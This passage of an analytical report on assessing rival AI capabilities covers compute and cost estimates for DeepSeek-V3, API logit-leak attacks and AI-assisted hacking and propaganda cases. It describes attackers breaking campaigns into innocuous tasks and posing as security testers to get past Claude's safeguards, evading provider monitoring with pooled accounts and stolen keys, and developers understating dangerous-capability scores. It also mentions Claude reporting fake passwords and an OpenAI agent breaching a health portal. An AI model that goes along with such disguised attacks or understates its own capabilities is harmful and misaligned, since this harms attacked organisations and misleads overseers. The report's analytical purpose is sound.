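Developers can have a reason to understate dangerous abilities, because a high score can lead to safeguards that make a model less useful. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety rules, and it launched the model with stronger safeguards and monitoring, which it admits can slow or stop legitimate work. A less scrupulous developer could avoid such measures by lowering its model's score, for example by testing with a small computing budget, using a poor harness or counting refusals as failures. METR's conclusion that Sol had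 not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement relied partly on OpenAI's scores, so understating them would have been in the company's interest. METR does not suggest that OpenAI did this.

Developers also have reasons to report lower scores because of how rivals might react. Very high Chinese scores could strengthen the case in Washington for tighter chip controls, and a model with a clear lead is attractive to distillers. If governments took the threat of sabotage under MAIM seriously, a state close to a decisive advantage would have the strongest reason to report low scores.

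Most of the known problems with scores made models look better than they were, perhaps partly because underreporting is harder to detect. Customers notice when a model performs worse than advertised, but outsiders can rarely show that a developer could have reported more. Developers also have more reason to look for errors that lower their scores. OpenAI published its ARC-AGI-3 study because Sol's score seemed too low. When it audited SWE-bench Verified, its engineers reviewed only tasks that o3 had struggled with, so they could find tests that were too strict but would have missed lenient ones among the other 362 tasks.

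An analyst should expect published scores in mathematics and programming to show a model at its best. Low scores for dangerous skills need more scrutiny, especially when a higher score would have delayed a release.

### Checking a developer's numbers

Replication catches calculation errors and undisclosed changes to the model or harness. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, reproduced OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's programming agent to check that its own set-up worked. But even a successful replication doesn't correct faults in the benchmark, and OpenAI thinks about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

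Held-out tests catch leaked and memorised answers if the developer has not seen the questions. Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, but OpenAI has exclusive access to some of the rest, so OpenAI's scores on the benchmark deserve slightly more doubt than Anthropic's or Moonshot's. Testers can also write new tasks from recent events, as OpenAI did for the second version of ExploitBench, but they have to replace these tasks as newer models train on later data.

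Committing to a set of tests in advance, as CAISI did for V4 Pro, prevents selective reporting. Testers also need to settle the scoring rules in advance. Without its usual rule for cheating, METR could have looked at the data and then chosen a figure for Sol anywhere from 11 to over 270 hours. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that developers should explain what has changed in a test whenever they revise a published score.

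Outside testers with special access catch things that customers cannot see. OpenAI gave METR the final version of Sol, a version with its restrictions removed, and the model's full reasoning. METR had to sign a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it did not change any conclusions at their request, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on private information. It warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A Chinese agency is unlikely to get such access, so some of its best evidence about OpenAI's models comes from testers who work with OpenAI's permission.

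## Estimating compute, cost and methods from a released model

Outsiders can also estimate the computing power, money and methods behind a released model. This helps them judge what the developer could do next, since a company that makes a good model with little computing power has efficient methods and would probably do better with more chips. Such estimates work best for Chinese open-weight models, because their developers tend to disclose more. One well-documented case is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024 and then turned into its reasoning model, R1.

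### Two ways to count the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. An analyst who knows the model's size and the amount of training text can estimate it as

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, and each parameter requires two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass works out how to reduce the prediction error by calculating, for each layer, how the error depends on the layer's parameters and on its inputs. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds about four per parameter. Updating the parameters adds little compute because it happens only once per large batch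 of text.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives both numbers. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a network with many specialised parts that uses only a few of them for any one token. About 37 billion parameters are active at a time, and DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

An analyst who used all 671 billion parameters by mistake would get an answer 18 times too high.

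The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's advertised top speed that the training run achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. DeepSeek reports using 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, including 2.664 million for the main run on the 14.8 trillion tokens. With 2,048 chips, that run took just under two months.

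DeepSeek's report doesn't give the utilisation, but an analyst can infer it by combining the two methods. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 operations by 2.664 million hours gives about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. A chip's peak speed depends on the precision of the numbers it handles. For 16-bit numbers, Epoch AI uses a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 for the H800, which makes V3's utilisation 35%. But DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* assumes the slower of two versions of the H800, with an 8-bit peak of 1.5 × 10^15, and gets about 23%. DeepSeek's description of how it linked the chips in each machine suggests it used the faster version, which would put utilisation near 17%.

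All but the highest of these figures are below the 30–50% that Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives as typical for large training runs. Epoch AI assumes 15–35% in its study of research spending, which covers the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Evidence for either range is thin, since only 22 of the models in another Epoch AI study have a utilisation estimate. An analyst who knew only DeepSeek's chips and hours, and assumed 40% of the faster version's 8-bit peak, would have overestimated V3's training compute by a factor of more than two.

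### Whether to believe DeepSeek's numbers

Anyone can check V3's size by downloading it, but outsiders must rely on DeepSeek's figures for training tokens and chip hours. These two figures constrain each other. If training on the reported number of tokens had taken ten times the reported hours, the chips would have run at less than 4% of their top speed, which no competent team would accept. To hide a much bigger run, DeepSeek would have had to understate the tokens as well.

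The amount of training text is also plausible for a model of this size. A common rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter, or 13.4 trillion for V3. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies this rule and its own formulas to V3 and predicts 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported figures. The paper concludes that DeepSeek followed the usual relationship between a model's size and its cost.

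Some people doubted the estimate because V3 seemed too good for so little compute. Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice as much and scored considerably lower. Epoch AI attributes the difference to better algorithms, because Llama lacked many of the design features that DeepSeek describes. If so, the comparison suggests that DeepSeek's methods were ahead of those Meta had used, which analysts could not have learned by counting Chinese chips.

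### How $5.6 million was calculated

The V3 report became famous for its cost figure, which is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek added the cost of turning V3 into a reasoning model when *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) assumes the same rental price.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
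| V3, main run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

These sums are what it would cost to rent the chips for the final runs. The V3 report states that its total excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The sums also leave out salaries. They depend on the assumed price of computing as well. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* predicts a cost of only $2.9 million, mainly because it assumes a lower price.

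DeepSeek also needed far more chips than the final run used. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the investment fund that founded it, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, spread over several sites. The companies used the chips for trading and serving customers as well as for research. V3's 2,048 chips would be about 4% of that total. The estimate is SemiAnalysis' belief and is much harder to check than V3's parameter count.

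The R1 figure is even easier to misread, because the $294,000 covers only the last stage of training. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* sets it beside a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, but Altman was talking about training models from scratch. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* adds the roughly $6 million for V3 and still finds the total well below the tens of millions that rival models are thought to have cost. That total leaves out the preparatory work on a smaller model, for which DeepSeek used Nvidia's older A100 chips. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, outside estimates for V3 range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, presumably because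 they include different costs.

### Why DeepSeek came as a surprise

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, investors sold technology shares because they feared that cheap Chinese models would threaten companies like Nvidia. Senior American officials were surprised too. But much of what alarmed them had been public since December 2024.

The V3 report listed the chips, the hours and the $5.6 million cost, and stated on the same page which costs that figure excluded. It showed V3 performing about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on standard benchmarks, and other laboratories could check those results because the weights were public. The report also disclosed that the R1 series existed, because DeepSeek had used models from it to teach V3 to reason.

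The report also explained how DeepSeek had coped with American export controls. The H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with them, calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. This particularly slows a mixture of experts, because the chips constantly have to pass tokens to whichever machine holds the right expert. DeepSeek limited each token to four machines and scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data moved between them. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* lists this communication software among V3's main advances, along with the partial use of 8-bit numbers. An official assessing whether the controls were working could have learned from the report that software had partly made up for the H800's slower communication.

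Nobody could have learned from the December report how good R1 would be. V3 solved 39.2% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, and R1 solved 79.8%, slightly more than OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek used OpenAI's reported score for o1 because the model was difficult to access from mainland China. The December report did show, however, that DeepSeek could build a model near the American frontier and was working on reasoning.

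Investors had most of the information they needed a month earlier, and many of them misread it when they did pay attention, mistaking the price of one training run for the price of building an AI company. The evidence about officials is weaker. Intelligence analysts may have read the V3 report and failed to interest their superiors, or may have distrusted a Chinese company's account of its own costs. CAISI tested R1 quickly, but the results stayed inside the government for months, which suggests that getting information was not the main difficulty.

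Some analysts were still misreading the V3 report in February. NSDPI's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, describes V3 as running mainly on A100 chips and says its use of a new H800 system is unconfirmed. Nobody outside DeepSeek had confirmed it, but the V3 report names the H800 and explains a problem DeepSeek found when adding up 8-bit numbers on that chip. NSDPI itself points out that 8-bit training needs a chip like the H800 or H100, so a model trained that way can't have run mainly on A100s.

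A government that has been surprised by a rival once may also overcorrect and see a lead that does not exist. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the think tank GovAI, argues in ChinaTalk that many people in Washington are "still living in the DeepSeek shock". They see American models ahead on benchmarks month after month and wonder whether China has a secret advantage that the benchmarks miss. In her view, this anxiety makes people believe selective evidence, such as China's large electricity supply or a few famous researchers who moved back.

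### What a model's files give away

Developers release an open-weight model with a configuration file, a short text file that software uses to assemble the weights. It usually lists the number of layers, the network width, the vocabulary size and, for a mixture-of-experts model, the number of experts. These details can reveal where a model came from.

In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest model, partly funded by Geniac, the government's AI programme. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the configuration files showed it was a version of DeepSeek V3. The article also traces Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, and another Geniac-funded model, by the laboratory Abeja, to Alibaba's Qwen models.

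An observer who relied on Rakuten's announcement would have overestimated Japan's AI capability. The compute formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Rakuten's model too, but DeepSeek did that training. Rakuten showed only that it could adapt a model of that size.

Matching configuration files are strong evidence, but not proof, that a model was built from V3, because DeepSeek published V3's design and another company could use it to train its own model. Comparing the weights would settle the question. Two models trained separately end up with very different weights, while fine-tuning usually leaves most weights close to their original values. Weights are also harder to disguise than a model's name or configuration file.

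### What an API can leak

Outsiders can't inspect a hosted model's files, but they can infer part of its design from its answers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues measured the width of several OpenAI models this way in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

Before producing each token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, often a few thousand long. The length of this list is the model's width, or hidden dimension. The final layer turns the list into one score for every token in the vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. Because all the scores come from this shorter list, any set of scores from a model with a width of 2,048 is a mixture of at most 2,048 basic patterns. Carlini and colleagues sent a model thousands of random prompts, collected the scores and counted the patterns. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, the count stopped rising at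 2,048, its true width.

OpenAI's API gave customers probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let them raise the score of any token they chose. The researchers raised four tokens at a time into the top five, compared each with the same reference token, and worked through the vocabulary until they had every token's score.

Carlini et al. (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the entire final layer of OpenAI's small models ada and babbage for less than $20, and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that the numbers were right and asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 Turbo widths. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used the same weakness and published an estimate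 of about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A model's width is only a rough clue to its size. Meta's early LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters has a width of 4,096, and the one with 65 billion has a width of 8,192. GPT-3.5 Turbo might therefore have been a small model, but it could also have been a mixture of experts with many more parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract more than the final layer.

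OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them, to block the method or make it more expensive. The paper suggests defences such as adding random noise to the scores and refusing requests that both ask for probabilities and adjust scores. A developer could also fake a model's width. Carlini and colleagues made a version of GPT-2 with a width of 768 look as if it had 1,024, so an observer who measured a current model could not be sure that the result was genuine.

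Finlayson and colleagues show that where an API still reveals enough scores, the method can also identify which model produced an output and detect certain kinds of update. A foreign tester could use it to check whether a hosted model had changed between two tests.

Price and speed give weaker clues to size. Reading a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 74 billion for V3. An H800 working at 30% of its 16-bit peak would process a million tokens in about four minutes, which costs roughly 14 cents at $2 an hour. A much lower price is weak evidence of a smaller model, since the company may have lower costs or be selling at a loss. A fast model may also be small, but according to DeepSeek's report, V3 can run faster by guessing several tokens ahead, with no change in its size.

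### What the count leaves out

The formula with the factor of 6 covers pre-training, the main run on a large body of text. It worked well for V3 because almost all of V3's computing went into that stage, but it works badly for models whose abilities come from later training.

The formula gives the same estimate for R1 as for V3, because both have 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active. An analyst relying on it could therefore miss R1's extra training, which used 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of what V3 took. That training doubled the score on the AIME problems and moved the model from ahead of 59% of human competitors to ahead of 96% on Codeforces, a programming contest site.

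Most of that extra computing went to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and the training software reinforces whatever led to good ones. The computing required depends on how many answers the model writes and how long they are. In one of DeepSeek's smaller experiments, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in every training step, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The finished weights do not record the number of training steps.

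Developers now spend much more on this stage than DeepSeek did on R1. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and will take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share falls from 67% to 7%. If a single model's training followed the same proportions, the formula would capture only about a ninth of the compute. The estimate is partly a projection and covers whole companies, so it can't be used to correct the formula's result for any one model.

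Synthetic data and distillation also hide compute, because when one model writes training text for another, the first model's compute doesn't appear in the second's token count. V3's post-training took only 5,000 GPU hours partly because DeepSeek already had R1-series models to supply the reasoning data, and the $5.6 million figure doesn't include the cost of making those models. Likewise, estimates for Chinese models trained on the output of American ones all leave out the compute that trained the American models, though analysts disagree about how much this copying helped.

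Developers also reuse their own models. Epoch AI lists 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP for both Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7, which came out less than three months apart, though GLM-4.7 scored three points higher on Epoch AI's capability index. When Epoch AI knows that a developer started from an existing model, it includes the compute used to train that model. If the developer has not revealed its starting point, an analyst may mistake the earlier model's main training run for a new one and count it twice.

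The hardware method could in principle cover all these stages, but it requires knowing which chips were used and for how many hours. DeepSeek's chips have been in dispute since 2025. American officials suspected the company of holding H100s, which export rules barred it from buying. According to The Decoder, Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered the H800s used for R1 before the rules tightened. Whether a single run used H100s or H800s hardly affects the estimate, because the two chips calculate at the same speed. The difference matters more for the number of experiments a company can run at once.

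For other Chinese companies, analysts often have to guess which chips and number format the developer used. Epoch AI's study of research spending converts a model's training compute into dollars by assuming 16-bit arithmetic on H800s, unless the developer reports using 8-bit numbers. A company that rented newer chips abroad, or used Chinese ones, could have had quite different costs.

### Estimates for the models of 2026

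Epoch AI maintains the best-known public database of these estimates and grades each one. An estimate should have a 90% chance of being within a given factor of the true value: 3 for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". The table applies those margins to some of the figures Epoch AI had published by May 2026.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Grade | 90% range | Capability index |
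|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 1.6 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^28 | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, open-weight) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident | 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 2.1 × 10^24 to 2.0 × 10^27 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 4.2 × 10^23 to 4.2 × 10^25 | 146.5 |
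| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 5.8 × 10^23 to 5.8 × 10^25 | 148.2 |

Several of the most important models of early 2026 have no compute figure, including closed American models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as well as the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI grades K2.6 as "Confident", but the grade covers only whichever of the model's size, data and compute Epoch has recorded, so it does not apply to compute when that entry is empty.

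The ranges are too wide for close comparisons. Epoch AI's central estimate of GPT-5's compute is 11 times that of Kimi K2.5's, but the ranges overlap so much that K2.5 could conceivably have used more. Compute predicts capability poorly across developers. Grok 4 scored only one point above DeepSeek-V3.2, although its estimated compute is about 120 times as high. Errors in the estimates may account for some of this mismatch, and DeepSeek had five more months to improve its methods.

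When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve to the scores and compute of models whose compute it knows, then finds the point on the curve that matches the score of the developer's model. The estimate assumes that the developer's methods are about as efficient as those behind the other models, which is what a rival would want to find out. A laboratory with much better algorithms would appear to have used more compute than it did. Epoch AI advises leaving these estimates out of studies of how compute relates to benchmark performance, and an intelligence analyst who treated one as independent evidence of capability would be counting the same scores twice.

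## What cyber and influence operations reveal about an adversary's AI

A government that uses AI to break into foreign networks or spread propaganda usually hopes nobody will notice, so investigators who catch it can learn things it would never have announced. They mostly learn how well the operators use AI, because the model often comes from another developer.

To get from an attack to an estimate of a rival's strongest system, an analyst has to answer four questions.

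| Question | Best evidence | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Did the attacker use AI? | The AI provider's logs, or files that contain requests to a model | Treating speed, volume or tidy code as proof |
| Which model? | Logs, or a model's name in malware or settings files | Mistaking a tool or a reseller for the model |
| Who was using it? | Servers, accounts and methods that match earlier operations | Inferring a government from a language or a tool |
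| What is the best system the user has? | Leaked internal documents | Assuming that the model in the attack is the best one available |

An analyst who is 90% sure of each of the first three answers, assuming the earlier ones are right, is only about 73% sure of all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

### What Anthropic saw in GTG-1002

The company that runs a hosted model has the best evidence, because it can see what each account asks and how the model responds. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group, which it named GTG-1002, using its programming agent Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed a few successful break-ins. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts,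 notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

The operators had built software that split each attack into small jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked like routine security work, and the operators claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Claude searched for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

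Anthropic attributes 80–90% of the tactical work to Claude, based on the pace and pattern of the requests. At the busiest times, several arrived per second, too fast for a person to have directed each step. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, as one would expect if it was analysing stolen files.

The company doesn't define the percentage, but it gives rough timings for two stages of an attack. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked two to six hours and a person five to 20 minutes. Claude's share of the time was therefore between 86% and 99%. That share excludes building the software and choosing the targets, which people did. The 80–90% figure is best read as an estimate of how much labour the attackers saved, and it doesn't show that Claude could have run most of an espionage campaign on its own.

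Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It claimed to have found passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so someone had to check its results. The group relied mostly on standard open-source security tools and wrote little malware of its own.

Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as server addresses and malware fingerprints, that defenders can look for in their own networks. Without them, outsiders could not link the campaign to attacks they had seen. Anthropic also attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group without explaining how it knew. It shared information privately with the authorities and some of the targets, who may have been able to check more of its account.

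Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), does include indicators for several other groups. It also describes the 2025 campaign more cautiously, as "suspected" state-sponsored activity. The case is strong evidence that someone used Claude for serious hacking, but weaker evidence about who it was. Anthropic can only see what people do with Claude, so it couldn't tell whether the group also used other models.

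### Finding AI without the provider's logs

Most investigators can't see such logs and have to work from what attackers leave behind. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a criminal group that planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google has high confidence that an AI model helped the group find and exploit the flaw, although it doesn't think the model was its own Gemini. The attack script had a textbook layout, many explanatory comments and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. The flaw was also a contradiction in the program's logic, a type of error that language models are better at spotting than traditional scanners are.

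The style of the script is good evidence that AI wrote it. It is weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a chatbot to write the code. The style also doesn't identify the model, because several companies' models write code this way.

Google found similar signs in two malware families that suspected Russian attackers used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain long stretches of useless code, probably meant to hide the harmful parts. One checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. Attackers can easily remove such clues, so an analyst who finds none cannot conclude that the attackers worked without AI. Some propagandists in Anthropic's 2026 cases told Claude to remove the signs of automated text.

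Malware with a model's name in its code gives much firmer evidence of which model an attacker uses. PROMPTSPY, which attacks Android phones, sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and receives instructions on where to tap. But Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model, and the malware's developer presumably chose it because it was good enough for that task. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks* (2025) summarises an earlier Google report on at least five malware families that use models such as Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder. Google linked them to groups including Russia's APT28 and North Korea's UNC1069, neither of which built the models.

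Even a provider with full logs can be wrong about who the user is. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a China-linked group using software that pools several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, which makes it harder for each company to see the whole operation or connect it to one person. Other attackers use stolen API keys, the codes that identify paying customers. A French-speaking activist described in Anthropic's 2026 report attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys, and his requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners.

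Resellers also make it harder to identify the model. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold discounted access to "Claude" but passed customers' requests to a different model. A hacker who bought this service would have believed he was using Claude, and investigators who later found his notes might have believed it too.

### The South Korean bank breaches

Attacks on South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026 show how assessments of AI use can change as evidence comes in. The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026) quotes Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, who thought AI use was highly likely because people could hardly have attacked so many institutions within days. His suspicion was reasonable, but speed is weak evidence because hackers have long used ordinary scripts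 to test many websites at once. Mint's *South Korea bank hacks* noted that the authorities had not established that AI carried out the attacks.

On 7 October the American security firm CrowdStrike published better evidence. The attacker had left folders on two servers open to the internet, exposing settings files and records of AI sessions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that the attacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 for some additional sessions.

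The DeepSeek model ran inside ARTEX, a program for testing network security that a Chinese engineer had published earlier in the year. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026) explains that ARTEX is not a model and has to connect to one, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, although some early coverage described it as a Chinese AI system. Traces of ARTEX alone would therefore have been consistent with an attack that ran entirely on an American model.

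The news reports about Claude have a similar problem. Several describe the attacker asking Claude where to sell stolen data, but the headlines may have named the program rather than the model that answered. The attacker was using Claude Code, which can also pass requests to other companies' models, and CrowdStrike found GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in some of those sessions. DeepSeek may also know little about its part, because the attacker probably reached its model through a reseller, according to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* (2026).

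CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. It based this on the choice of ARTEX and on instructions written in Chinese. In one session the user asked for help with a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong province. But the user had first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make the researcher 19, according to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026). Police had found 28 internet addresses connected to the attacks, most of which served to hide the attacker's location. They had not ruled out an organised group.

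None of this points to the Chinese government. Lim warned against blaming China on the basis of a Chinese-language tool, since anyone can download and modify such software. An AI intrusion may not even have a hostile person behind it, as Australia found when it traced a breach of a government health portal to one of OpenAI's own agents.

The damage is also a poor measure of the model's ability, because the number of victims depended heavily on how much data each breached service held. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, Kookmin Bank 119 and Hana Bank 89. The attacker got in through less protected services, such as one that loan brokers use to check applications, and did not need to reach the banks' core systems. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had already done well at finding weaknesses in web applications in tests by the firm A Security, so its part in these breaches adds little to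 what testers knew about the model.

The case shows that a capable public model and a free tool can be enough for several break-ins in a short time. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China call it an early warning. American analysts can learn more from the case about how criminals might use Chinese models than about any system the Chinese state keeps to itself.

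### Borrowed models

State-backed hackers often use models from other countries too. Anthropic found a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, running much of its work through Claude. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic connects it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russian foreign intelligence. In July 2025 the North Korean group Kimsuky used ChatGPT to make a photo for a fake South Korean military ID, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korean hackers use AI-generated fake IDs to target South Koreans* (2025). The table includes these and other cases.

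| User | Reported connection | Models | Developers' countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Chinese state | Claude | United States |
| GTG-20006 | Russian state | Claude | United States |
| APT27 | China | Gemini | United States |
| Kimsuky | North Korean state | ChatGPT | United States |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha | Claude | United States |
| Korean bank attacker | Chinese speaker, no known state link | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3, Grok 4.6 | China and United States |

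Every model in the table was either available for the public to download or offered to customers by a company. The attackers differed in how well they used these models. GTG-20006 built a system that checked whether security products had detected its malware and rewrote it until they no longer did. GTG-10007, whose operators included two undergraduates, automated a search for flaws in network equipment and made more than a dozen possible discoveries in one month.

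This kind of skill matters to a rival because it carries over to better models. A team with working software for dividing up an attack can connect a stronger model as soon as it gets one. Observers should therefore treat an operation as evidence of what the team can do with a given model, and expect that team to do more within months as public models improve.

A Russian or Chinese group's use of Claude, however, reveals nothing about the quality of its country's own models, so the table doesn't show that either state lacks strong systems. Most of the cases in the table come from American AI companies, which can see only their own customers. Anthropic based one study of attackers' methods on 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. That sample excludes attackers who escaped detection or never used Claude. A Chinese agency running its own model on its own servers would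 appear in neither Anthropic's data nor Google's, so these reports would look much the same whether or not such a model existed.

The Korean case is a better test because investigators found the attacker's files without help from a model's developer. They found public models there too. But a single thief is unlikely to have access to a state's secret system, as are students and many contractors. A fair test would need several operations by elite government units in which investigators recovered the software behind the attack, and few such cases are public.

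The state-backed group GTG-1002 used Claude even though the American company behind it could watch the group, ban its account and tell the authorities. This suggests that Claude was better for the job than whatever the group had at home. It is weaker evidence of what the rest of the Chinese state has. An agency might reserve its best model for a few teams, or let others use foreign services so as not to expose it. Some groups may prefer tools they know, especially if a stolen key lets them use those tools at someone else's expense.

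Attempts to access an unreleased model would be more telling. Anthropic reports that a Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, without success. This person probably had nothing better. If a government's own hackers did the same, it would be some evidence that they also lacked a better model, although they might instead want to study or copy the rival's.

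The American reports could also become less informative. As Chinese open-weight models improve, Chinese hackers have less reason to use services that monitor them. Anthropic and Google might then report fewer Chinese cases even as Chinese use of AI in hacking grew. Safeguards could also limit what the reports reveal. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and thinks their safeguards are one reason. All the hacking cases in its September report involved the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so even for American models, these cases understate what attackers could do without safeguards.

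### Propaganda: scale, quality and effect

Influence operations are harder to interpret than break-ins because it's often unclear whether they succeeded. Their scale, quality, and effect are also easy to confuse. Scale is how much material an operation produces, quality is how convincing that material is, and effect is how much it changes what people believe or do. AI has made it easy to produce a lot of material, so a large operation is no longer a sign of a strong model.

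The most detailed documents on a Chinese propaganda system come from GoLaxy, a company with ties to state research institutes. In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University published an analysis of 399 pages of its internal papers. The papers describe a system that collects social media posts, builds psychological profiles of individuals and writes messages for fake accounts that resemble real people. The company had gathered information on at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. The papers also refer to work on Hong Kong and Taiwan's 2024 election. GoLaxy denied running such operations.

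Leaked papers like these are valuable because they don't depend on what an American provider can see, so they could in principle reveal a system that has never been outside China. But internal papers can describe plans as if they were finished products, particularly if the company wants to impress officials or customers. The GoLaxy papers are good evidence of what the company wanted to build and whom it was interested in, but not of how persuasive its messages were or whether its model was better than public ones.

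Using foreign AI services can also reveal such plans. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a ChatGPT user connected to Chinese law enforcement had used the service almost like a diary, entering reports on a covert campaign against critics of the Chinese government that involved hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts. The user also asked for a plan to discredit Japan's incoming prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but hashtags attacking her appeared online anyway. OpenAI had learned a great deal about the organisation and its staff, but the hashtags could have come from another model or from people.

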